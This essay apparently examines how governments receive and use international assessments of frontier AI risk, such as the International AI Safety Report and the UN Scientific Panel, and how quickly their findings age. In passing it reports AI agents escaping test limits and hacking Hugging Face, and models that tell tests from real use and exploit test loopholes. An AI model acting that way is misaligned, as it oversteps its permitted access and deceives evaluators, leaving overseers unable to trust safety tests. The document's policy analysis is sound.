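# How national science advice systems use international assessments of frontier AI risk

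## Science advice to governments and how to tell whether it is used

Governments regularly consult scientists before deciding what to do about a problem. The people and bodies through which a government gets this advice make up its science advice system. On some problems, above all climate change, governments have also jointly commissioned an international assessment, a report in which experts from many countries together state what they know about a risk.

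Since 2023 governments have done the same for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. The main assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN General Assembly has since appointed 40 experts to a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel).

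In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks by source. Some come from people who misuse AI. Criminals and state-associated groups already use it in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a set of real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Other risks come from malfunctions. The most serious of these is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that current systems could not yet pose that risk. The remaining risks come from the wide use of AI across society, and include job losses and harm to people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

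Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly but evidence of harm arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so advisers in each country have to develop their own.

### Three kinds of adviser

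A head of government, a cabinet or a minister appoints a chief science adviser, normally a senior researcher, and may also appoint a council of outside scientists. Both answer to the office that appointed them.

National academies are self-governing bodies of scholars who elect their own new members, so ministers do not usually choose the members. The academies answer to their members, although governments often pay for their studies.

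Ministries hire their own expert advisers, and ministers set up testing institutes, the government bodies that evaluate AI models. Both the advisers and the institutes answer to a minister through the ministry. For example, Australia's new AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, according to the University of Melbourne's *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*

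The Expert Advisory Panel, a group of government nominees, comments on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*. Its members included Canada's Chief Science Advisor, a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an official of Kenya's ICT ministry, as well as several people from universities and one from Sony (Bengio, 2025).

### The path of a finding

A finding must pass through five steps to get from an assessment to a government's public position. A finding from the 2026 edition can illustrate these steps. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

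The first step is drafting, in which the writers decide what the evidence supports and how firmly to state it. For the International AI Safety Report, they receive comments from the Panel and other reviewers but have full discretion over the content.

The next step is reception, in which somebody in government gets the report, perhaps reads it, and passes it on. This step often leaves a trace. On 29 January 2025 Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, sent the first edition of the International AI Safety Report to the chair of the House of Commons committee on science. Australia's industry ministry put the report's *Second key update* (2025), a supplement between editions, on its own website and named the Australian on the Panel. Neither act shows that anyone took in a finding, and the report's content can already be misreported at this stage. IISD, a sustainable development institute,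 wrote in its news digest *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* that the 2026 edition "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure and better detection of AI-generated content. Bengio and colleagues had listed these as examples of what societies can do, and had made no recommendations.

In the third step, translation into advice, a country's own advisers work out what the finding means at home. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by cautioning that risks may take different forms in different countries. Given the finding about tests, a testing institute might tell its minister that a developer's clean test result deserves less trust than it did a year ago, and that a regulator who relies on such results needs another source of assurance.

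Then a person or body with authority makes a decision. A choice to do nothing belongs here too, provided that somebody weighed the advice.

In the last step, the government publicly explains what it made of the advice. Sometimes a parliament has to ask for this explanation. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then wrote to the UK's AI minister on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), asking how confident the government was in developers' testing before release and whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough. It asked for a reply by 18 September and intended to publish its letter and the reply.

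Those questions are very close to the finding about tests, but the incident prompted them, and the letter does not mention the International AI Safety Report. What officials do can match a finding even if the finding did not cause it. This is the main difficulty in recognising uptake, a government's use of a finding.

### What counts as use

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who had long worked with the US government, gave the classic account of what it means to use research in 1979. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* distinguishes seven meanings, according to AcaWiki's summary. Later writers have condensed them. *The political use of knowledge in the policy process* (Daviter, 2015) works from the common division into instrumental use (in a decision), conceptual use (in thinking) and political use (as justification).

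Most people think of science advice as being used when an official applies a finding to a decision. Weiss thought this needed an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances": a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and clear findings that reach them while they are wrestling with the issue and do not offend strong political interests. Such direct use is rare. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, estimates that programmes chosen for their proven effectiveness made up less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011. Frontier AI meets few of Weiss's conditions, because the findings are uncertain and the commercial interests are large.

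Australia may be a case in which the government used the advice it received. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and its *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* called the existing regulatory system "not fit for purpose". It dropped the proposal in December 2025. According to *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the government acknowledged that responses to its consultation had partly shaped the new plan. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had also advised against new regulation except as a last resort. The decision matched that advice, and together with the government's acknowledgement this is about as much evidence of use as one can usually expect. However, the Commission's advice was about economic growth, not frontier risk.

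Advice takes longer to change how officials think. They absorb an idea and begin to define a problem differently, often without remembering where the idea came from. Weiss called this process "knowledge creep", and Daviter quotes her guess that decision makers may need five or ten years or more to respond to consistent evidence. That is slow for a subject whose international assessment needed a new edition after thirteen months. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, for example, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a member quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on future autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Bengio and colleagues call this risk loss of control, and the idea is now part of how a security chief and a legislator describe AI. The exchange does not show whether it reached them through the International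 AI Safety Report, AI researchers or some other route. Ideas that spread this way also get distorted, and Weiss warned that the result could be "endarkenment" as easily as enlightenment.

Research is used as justification when it serves, in Weiss's phrase, "to support a predetermined position". Kyle's letter to the committee chair looks like an example. It opens with the government's new AI blueprint "to accelerate growth", published earlier that month, then describes the steps taken on safety and concludes that Britain can now harness AI's potential. It mentions the enclosed Report only after that, apparently as proof that safety is in hand. The blueprint's earlier date does not settle whether the government's position came before the research, since the UK's own AI institute helped to run the Report's secretariat and officials would have known the drafts.

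It is tempting to treat this last kind as fake use, and I think the temptation should be resisted.

The National Research Council points out that when one side argues from evidence, its opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged. Daviter adds that officials also use knowledge to win or contest authority over an issue, and that a new finding can change who is in charge of it. In Australia, Home Affairs leads on AI and national security, while sector regulators keep responsibility for harms in their own fields. A finding about biological weapons strengthens Home Affairs' claim to authority, and a finding about biased hiring tools strengthens the regulators' claim.

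A citation is weak evidence of which of these has happened. The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025), which replaced the guardrails proposal, cites the International AI Safety Report once in its chapter on safety. The citation is in a passage on Australia's "pivotal role" in AI safety science, which presents the Report as something Australians contributed to. The chapter does not base any of its measures, from consumer law to the new institute, on the Report's findings. A missing citation is equally weak evidence, because officials rarely cite an idea that has changed how they think.

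The policy a government adopts does not show whether it used the advice. Bengio and colleagues warn against acting too early as well as too late, so a minister could read the whole International AI Safety Report, decline to regulate and still have used it. Better evidence would be a recorded position that changed after the finding arrived, together with a document that gives the finding as the reason. Even then, some doubt would remain. The National Research Council concluded that the boundaries between kinds of use are blurred, and that officials probably cannot draw them sharply when they explain what they did.

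### When advice works

If use is hard to observe, one can at least ask what makes it likely. The best-known answer comes from a group at Harvard. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how scientific information reached decision makers in American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that the information needs three qualities in the eyes of the people meant to use it:

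- Credibility: they find it scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- Salience, or relevance: it bears on a choice they actually face, and arrives in time.
- Legitimacy: they regard the process that produced it as unbiased and fair, with proper regard for their own concerns.

Science advice can fail if it seriously lacks any one of relevance, credibility and legitimacy, even if it is strong on the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked relevance because the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions the assessors had chosen, and they largely ignored it. In its early years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had trouble with legitimacy, as participants from developing countries began to object that too few of their scientists were involved.

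The qualities also conflict with each other. Involving officials makes the work more relevant, but outsiders may then suspect that politics has biased the science. The International AI Safety Report openly accepts this trade-off. It makes no recommendations, which protects its credibility and makes it easier for governments with very different policies to back the same text, but it loses some relevance because ministers mostly want to know what to do. Domestic advisers can restore that relevance. An institute inside a ministry is well placed to do so, though it looks less independent than an academy.

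The published version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), makes a milder claim than the working paper: advice that has all three qualities is "more likely to be effective". The work drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, and *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* later applied much the same test to health advice. Frontier AI is a harder setting than fisheries or rainfall because the developers hold much of the evidence and, as Bengio and colleagues note, have incentives not to share it. The test can also become circular. Credibility here means credibility as the audience perceives it, and it is easy to decide afterwards that the advice a government followed must have been credible. The test is therefore useful only if it is applied before looking at the outcome.

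### Whether science and policy are separate stages

The five-step path assumes that scientists first establish a finding and governments then act on it. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies at Harvard, has disputed that picture since the 1980s. She argues that people negotiate the border between science and policy case by case, as they debate which questions are technical and who has the standing to answer them. Cash and colleagues cite her work and accept that such borders are socially constructed. *Crafting Usable Knowledge for Sustainable Development* (Clark, van Kerkhoff and colleagues, 2016), which one of them co-wrote, goes further and describes how making knowledge and making decisions shape one another, a process known as co-production. The National Research Council similarly concludes from studies of policymaking that decisions seldom move through tidy stages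 and that a single decision maker rarely has the power to apply a finding alone.

A version of the picture Jasanoff attacks also appears in AI policy. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) divides the work that comes before policy into generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus, and treats the International AI Safety Report as synthesis. Bommasani grants that evidence and consensus are entangled in practice, but separates them because AI has plenty of evidence and, in Bommasani's view, no proper mechanism for forming consensus. The separation is a reasonable way to find a gap, but it does not answer Jasanoff's point that policy is already involved by the time anyone starts generating evidence.

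The history of the Report supports her view to a fair degree. Governments commissioned it and nominated the Panel. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, but after a consultation the 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on frontier risks. There were good reasons for this, including to avoid duplicating the UN Scientific Panel. Still, choosing which harms to assess is partly political, and it determines which findings the Report can offer governments.

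Later steps on the path also influence earlier ones. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*, report that the Australian government scrapped its own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. That decision, the fourth step, determined who would be available to translate the next finding, the third step.

The path is worth keeping because each step involves identifiable people and tends to leave documents behind, so one can compare the wording of a finding before and after a step and say where it changed or stopped. It leaves out the slow influence that Weiss described, which bypasses the steps, and the politics of choosing the questions. It also makes the people involved look more separate than they are. The UK AI Security Institute helps to run the Report's secretariat and, according to a minister's April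 2026 answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also builds the evidence on AI risks that informs government decisions. It therefore works at both the first and third steps, so the steps are best understood as jobs, and one organisation may do several of them.

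## How the international AI risk reports are written and how fast they age

Governments commissioned both international assessments of frontier AI but do not control the wording of either. Scientists write the texts, decide what to leave out and choose how firmly to state each finding. They also have to stop reading new research at some point to finish, and the research moves so fast that a finding can be badly out of date by the time it reaches a minister's advisers.

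### Making the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the governments at Bletchley Park asked for an evidence base on general-purpose AI. Their joint declaration highlighted risks from frontier AI, such as misuse and loss of control, as well as wider effects on fairness, privacy and human rights. Bengio and colleagues still cite the declaration to explain the Report's scope.

Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, within weeks of the first edition, and ran until July. Bengio chaired the work. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria led the writing, and a team of more than 30 drafted the chapters. None of the writers lists a frontier AI developer as an employer.

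Outside specialists read early drafts of the chapters. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose own products the report assesses. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate", so companies and governments had to persuade them on the merits.

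Experts nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD sit on the Expert Advisory Panel. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition and has nobody on the panel. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers jointly had full discretion over the content. Governments approve the wording of climate report summaries, but they do not approve the wording of this report. Bengio, the chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text, although according to its disclaimer it may not represent his views or those of any contributor or supporting government.

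This arrangement prevents diplomats from changing the findings, but it also means that no government has endorsed them. A minister can therefore reject a finding without having to explain a change of position.

Independent writers produce the Report, but the UK government does much of the administration. The secretariat consisted of nine staff from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright, and letters about the Report go to the UK's science ministry.

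The International AI Safety Report (2026) came out on 3 February 2026, according to its press release, shortly before an AI summit in India. The British and Indian AI ministers each wrote a foreword. Britain's Kanishka Narayan hoped that shared understanding would build trust, enable adoption and bring prosperity. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Both ministers were already interpreting the Report in terms of their own national policies, though neither disputed its findings.

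### Scope, recommendations and doubt in the 2026 edition

The evidence dilemma explains most of the choices in the 2026 edition. Developers can improve a model in a few months, but it takes longer to learn how it affects a labour market or how much it helps criminals, because people have to use it before researchers can collect and check the data. A government therefore always decides with evidence about older systems, whether it acts early or waits.

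Bengio and colleagues responded by concentrating on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reason that the dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is most limited, so a careful summary is most useful there. The category still includes job losses and damage to people's ability to think for themselves, as well as catastrophes. It no longer includes bias, so an adviser who needs evidence on biased hiring tools has to look elsewhere.

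The dilemma gives the Report another reason to make no recommendations, besides the need to keep many governments on board. Governments must choose whether to risk a useless rule by acting early or a late one by waiting, and evidence about AI cannot settle how bad one mistake is compared with the other. The Report therefore describes what each option does. Bengio and colleagues report that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, bring research and commercial benefits, particularly to people with few resources. They also report that nobody can recall these models after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. They leave governments to decide whether to restrict such models.

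The reports express uncertainty about AI progress up to 2030, which could slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. Four OECD scenarios and a set of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute make this range more specific. The reports also distinguish between kinds of current evidence. Harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity now have solid empirical support, while the case for some future risks rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

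Some statements need careful reading. The finding that developers could not rule out their models helping novices make biological weapons is about what the tests could show, and a hurried official could easily misreport it as showing that the models do help novices. Bengio and colleagues also write that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, without the probability range that reports with calibrated language attach to such words.

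Where experts disagree, the Report describes the competing views instead of merging them into one. For example, some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses from automation, while others expect lower employment and wages. Early evidence showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Disagreement among the Report's contributors is harder to see. According to the introduction, they differ on some points, but it does not list the points or the people.

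### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN Scientific Panel has a more formal origin. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly created it by adopting resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where all member states discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The Panel must write an annual report and present it at the Dialogue, which has no power to regulate. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI.

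An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. No nationality may have more than two members. Two Americans and two Chinese researchers sit on the Panel, so American scientists help write this assessment even though their government nominated nobody to comment on the other assessment. Members must disclose conflicts of interest and promise not to take instructions from any government.

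The panel's 40 members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They then had about three months to write the preliminary report, and by the panel's own account they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online in that time (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). UN staff and three editors from the United Nations University supported them, but the UN does not review or approve the findings. Wider consultation with outside experts is planned for later. The preliminary report was therefore quicker to produce but less thoroughly checked than the International AI Safety Report, whose writers took a year and went through two rounds of review.

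The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The members endorse it by "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. As in the International AI Safety Report, readers cannot tell from the endorsement who disagrees with what.

The UN Scientific Panel's findings cover seven fields, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. Much of the material concerns who has power over the technology. The Panel reports that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%, that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. AI also serves most languages poorly. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak, has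 rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

The UN Scientific Panel is blunter about testing than elsewhere. It says that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models and that government experts mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

### Comparing the two

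| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN Scientific Panel, preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Writers | Chair and a team of over 30 | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
| Responsibility for the text | Ultimately the chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Outside comment | Specialists, government nominees, companies, civil society | Wider consultation to follow |
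| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Newest evidence | Published before December 2025 | As late as 28 May 2026 |
| Occasion | India's AI summit, February 2026 | Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 |

The UN Scientific Panel can claim broader authority, because every member state had a say in creating it. The International AI Safety Report has had more scrutiny and covers frontier risks in more depth. The two mostly agree, but their differences in emphasis matter to an adviser choosing what to quote to a minister. On loss of control, the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose the risk. Five months later, the UN Scientific Panel wrote that the risk grows significantly as AI systems are given more freedom to act, and that nobody has reliable methods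 for keeping control of highly autonomous ones. These statements would leave a minister with different impressions, though both can be true, because the first describes what systems could do in late 2025 and the second describes the direction of change and the state of the safeguards.

The UN Scientific Panel lists the extent of the biological weapons risk from terrorists and other non-state groups among its evidence gaps, and its mandate excludes military matters. It also gives figures for the employment pattern described in the International AI Safety Report. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

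The mandates of both bodies rule out telling governments what to do, but the UN text comes closer to doing so. It says that AI agents demand action and that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to build safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform a promising option for continuous dialogue between developers and governments. That is an odd scientific finding for a body inside the UN to offer, and advisers in governments that are wary of the UN will notice it.

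The International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report are not independent confirmations of each other. Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the panel behind the second. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The preliminary report also cites the International AI Safety Report, including on the evidence dilemma and the dependence on developer goodwill. Its version of the dilemma puts more weight on the danger of acting too late and less on the danger of bad rules becoming entrenched.

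Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reproduced statements by the panel's co-chairs. Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa objected to the forces driving the technology and argued that they will not deliver its benefits.

### How fast a finding ages

A report's findings start to age at its evidence cut-off, the date after which new research is no longer considered. The cut-off for the 2026 International AI Safety Report was the end of November 2025, so its newest evidence was about two months old at publication.

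If a capability doubles every D months, then after L months it has doubled L/D times and grown by a factor of 2^(L/D).

The most widely used value for the doubling time, D, comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it doubles 3.3 times in twelve months, which is about a tenfold increase.

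The table shows the growth factor for that rate and for two slower ones. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025, and the UN Scientific Panel gave a range of four to seven months in July 2026.

| Doubling time | 2 months old | 7 months old | 12 months old | 24 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 64 |
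| 3.6 months | 1.5 | 3.8 | 10 | 102 |

At the fastest rate, a finding from the 2026 cut-off was off by a factor of 1.5 on publication day, nearly four when delegates met in Geneva, and ten by December 2026. The last column matters for legislation, because turning a finding into a law can easily take two years.

The estimated growth rate also goes out of date. An adviser who read the 2026 edition in February and applied its seven-month doubling time would have expected capabilities to triple by December. At the newer rate, they grew about tenfold.

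A growth factor of ten does not mean ten times the danger, because an agent that can work on longer software tasks may be no better at making a pathogen. The formula applies only to quantities that have been measured and found to grow steadily. Many findings hardly age. Next year, developers will still have reasons to withhold information, and open-weight models will still be impossible to recall.

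Findings that a danger is absent are the most likely to go out of date. A capability at a tenth of some worrying level reaches that level in D × log₂(10) months if it doubles every D months, which is about twelve months when D is 3.6. The judgement that current systems could not pose a loss-of-control risk rested on evidence from 2025. It may still hold, but an adviser who repeats it at the end of 2026 needs newer evidence.

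Writers can word findings so that an official who reads them a year later will still understand them correctly. The UN Scientific Panel reported that AI agents beat human researchers on research engineering tasks of up to two hours, with lower success rates on eight-hour tasks. Because models had improved since that experiment, it called the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Half an hour and 27 hours

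The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI agents could "reliably" finish some coding jobs that would take a human programmer about half an hour. A year earlier, the limit had been below ten minutes. By November 2026, public models had reached jobs of up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment and colleagues. That is 54 times longer than the report's figure, and about five times what a year's growth at METR's own rate would produce.

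How often the agents succeed explains most of the puzzle. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined METR's measure, the time horizon, as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is estimated. METR works out how long each task takes a human expert, runs the model on the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon for 80% success is much shorter.

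The headline finding about half-hour tasks gives no success rate, but "reliably" must mean more than half the time. METR's figures show how much the success rate matters. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026, before the International AI Safety Report came out, the best model on METR's tasks already had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The two figures differ tenfold, although there was hardly any time between them for capabilities to grow.

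METR also changed its tasks. The original set combined two existing collections with 66 shorter new tasks. METR revised the set in January 2026 and used new, harder tasks for the November figures. METR (2026) found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It also reported that it had timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Uncertainty grew as models approached the limits of the test. For the model that followed the five-hour one, Cotra gives a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

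METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The analysis did not test for a bias that could arise if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, give or take 10%, horizons grow roughly eightfold to thirteenfold in a year.

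An adviser updating the finding for a minister should therefore not replace "half an hour" with "27 hours". It is safer to say that agents could reliably do some half-hour tasks in late 2025, and that the length of the tasks they can complete has since grown about tenfold on METR's measure. Even that assumes that reliable performance has grown as fast as performance at a 50% success rate.

### Key updates

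To stay current, the International AI Safety Report began issuing short supplements called key updates, two of which appeared in late 2025. The 25 November update covered safeguards and risk management. It reported that 12 companies had published safety frameworks that year, that implementation was mixed, and that outsiders could hardly verify whether the companies followed them. It also reported that protections against misuse had improved but still failed against sophisticated attacks.

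The finding about the 12 companies reappeared in the February edition, so the update gave it to governments ten weeks earlier. That is a modest gain, but it took little effort, and a ministry can pass on a short text on one topic more easily than a full edition.

No further update seems to have followed the February edition. Australia's industry ministry last revised its page on the November supplement on 1 June 2026, and still described the supplement as the second of two updates from the International AI Safety Report. If there has been none since, governments spent most of 2026 relying on a report with a 2025 cut-off, while the doubling time became shorter than in the year that had two updates.

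To keep its report current, the UN Scientific Panel intends to update it during the year and issue thematic briefs on urgent subjects, including child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules. According to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That will be ten months after the Geneva meeting, long enough for a nearly sevenfold change at METR's latest rate.

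### Whether waiting for evidence favours inaction

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had called for more evidence to delay regulation. They proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

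The International AI Safety Report gives the main reply to this objection, which is that early rules can also fail and are hard to undo. Casper was a member of the Report's writing group. The Report also presents delay as a danger and does not advise governments to wait. The objection applies to governments that treat the lack of a firm finding as permission to do nothing, which the Report's cautious wording makes fairly easy.

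The speed at which evidence goes out of date strengthens the critics' case. If a government waits a year for better evidence on a frontier model, the best models by then can handle tasks ten times as long, and somebody can then ask for evidence on those. Developers also hold much of the data and decide what to share, so they partly control how long governments wait.

A rule that names a particular test or level of capability goes out of date as quickly as the finding behind it, and a legislature will usually take longer to revise the rule than scientists take to write a new report. A duty to register models or report incidents avoids most of this problem because it does not depend on how capable current models are. The resulting reports also provide evidence for the next decision.

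## Who carries the reports into each government

Someone in each government has to read the international assessments and pass them on. For the International AI Safety Report, the Expert Advisory Panel does this. Its members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the notice accompanying Bengio's July 2025 membership list.

The notice sets no audience or deadline for this work, so how far a finding gets within government depends mostly on where the nominee works. A chief science adviser can take it directly to a minister, while a professor first has to find an interested official.

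### Where the nominees work

The list covers the 30 countries that Britain invited to the Bletchley summit. Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone, which leaves 28 people. By the employer or office given for them, they divide as follows:

- Ministries and central government offices: 8 (France, Italy, Kenya, Nigeria, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, the United States)
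- Government agencies for technology or innovation: 3 (Israel, Saudi Arabia, Singapore)
- Research institutes and funders, mostly public: 4 (China, Germany, Ireland, Spain)
- Universities: 3 (Brazil, Chile, India)
- Chief science advisers: 3 (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom)
- Advisory councils and committees: 2 (the Netherlands, Ukraine)
- Companies: 2 (Japan, Mexico)
- Other bodies that promote AI or new technology: 2 (Indonesia, Rwanda)
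- Unclear: 1 (South Korea, whose entry repeats the Nigerian nominee's job title, evidently by mistake)
- Testing institutes: 0

Some of these classifications are debatable. The British and New Zealand advisers are both based in ministries, and counting them there would raise the number of nominees in ministries and agencies from 11 to 13.

All 11 work on digital policy, industry, commerce or innovation, and none comes from a ministry of health, defence or the interior. The reports therefore usually first reach the part of government that wants the technology to spread. This suits findings about jobs or adoption, but findings about biological weapons also need to reach the people who plan for an outbreak or an attack. Those people work elsewhere, and a digital ministry may not think to send them a long report about AI.

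The nominees' technical knowledge also varies. The American nominee was a deputy general counsel, the Italian was a legal expert, and the Turkish nominee ran a ministry's EU and foreign relations. People with these backgrounds can tell a minister how other governments will react to a text, but they are less likely to notice that a finding rests on a weak experiment.

The absence of testing institutes is odd, since their staff are among the officials best able to judge the evidence. Two connections partly make up for it. The UK AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat. The EU's nominee, who is not in the national count, comes from the European AI Office, which applies the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Elsewhere, institutes probably see the findings only when they are published, unless their country's nominee shares a draft.

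The person who holds a country's seat can also change. When the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* announced the first panel in February 2024, the British member was Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, whose job covers the whole of government. By July 2025 Chris Johnson, who advises only the science ministry, held the seat. That ministry sponsors the Report, so Johnson is close to the people who know it best but further than McLean from the rest of Whitehall.

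### Nine governments compared

The table shows what happened to the International AI Safety Report in nine places. The nominees are those of July 2025, except in Australia, which filled its seat later. "None found" is based on a general news search, not a search of each government's records, so some of these governments may have responded in ways the search missed.

| | Nominee and employer | Official body that published or republished it | Official response |
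|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser, science ministry | UK government website (2025 edition) | Letter to a parliamentary committee (2025); minister's foreword (2026) |
| United States | Abby Warren, Commerce Department; nobody for the 2026 edition | None found | Declined to back the 2026 edition |
| European Union | Juha Heikkilä, European AI Office | None found | None found |
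| China | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | None found | None found |
| India | Balaraman Ravindran, Indian Institute of Technology Madras | None found | Minister's foreword (2026) |
| Australia | Liming Zhu, CSIRO, the national science agency | Industry ministry (both editions and an update) | One citation in the National AI Plan |
| Canada | Mona Nemer, Chief Science Advisor | None found | None found |
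| Japan | Hiroaki Kitano, Sony | None found | None found |
| Kenya | Mary Kerema, ICT ministry | None found | None found |

Very little in the last column is a response in which a government says what it will do about a finding. The two forewords were published with the Report, so they could not be responses to it. The British letter enclosed a copy of the Report, and the Australian plan cited it in passing.

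India's foreword comes closest to discussing the findings. Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentioned testing for dangerous capabilities, noted that ways of managing the risks are still immature, and called for closing the evidence gaps alongside innovation. Vaishnaw also wrote that the edition reviews the "concentration of power". The edition has no chapter on that, but it is a major theme of the UN Scientific Panel and a long-standing concern of countries that buy AI from abroad.

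Australia did the most to share the text with its own officials and citizens. Its industry ministry has a page for each full edition and one for the November 2025 update. The page for the latest edition, titled *International AI safety report 2026*, lists Zhu and the Australian groups that contributed, then briefly summarises three kinds of risk: malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, such as giving misleading information; and systemic risks, such as those to the labour market.

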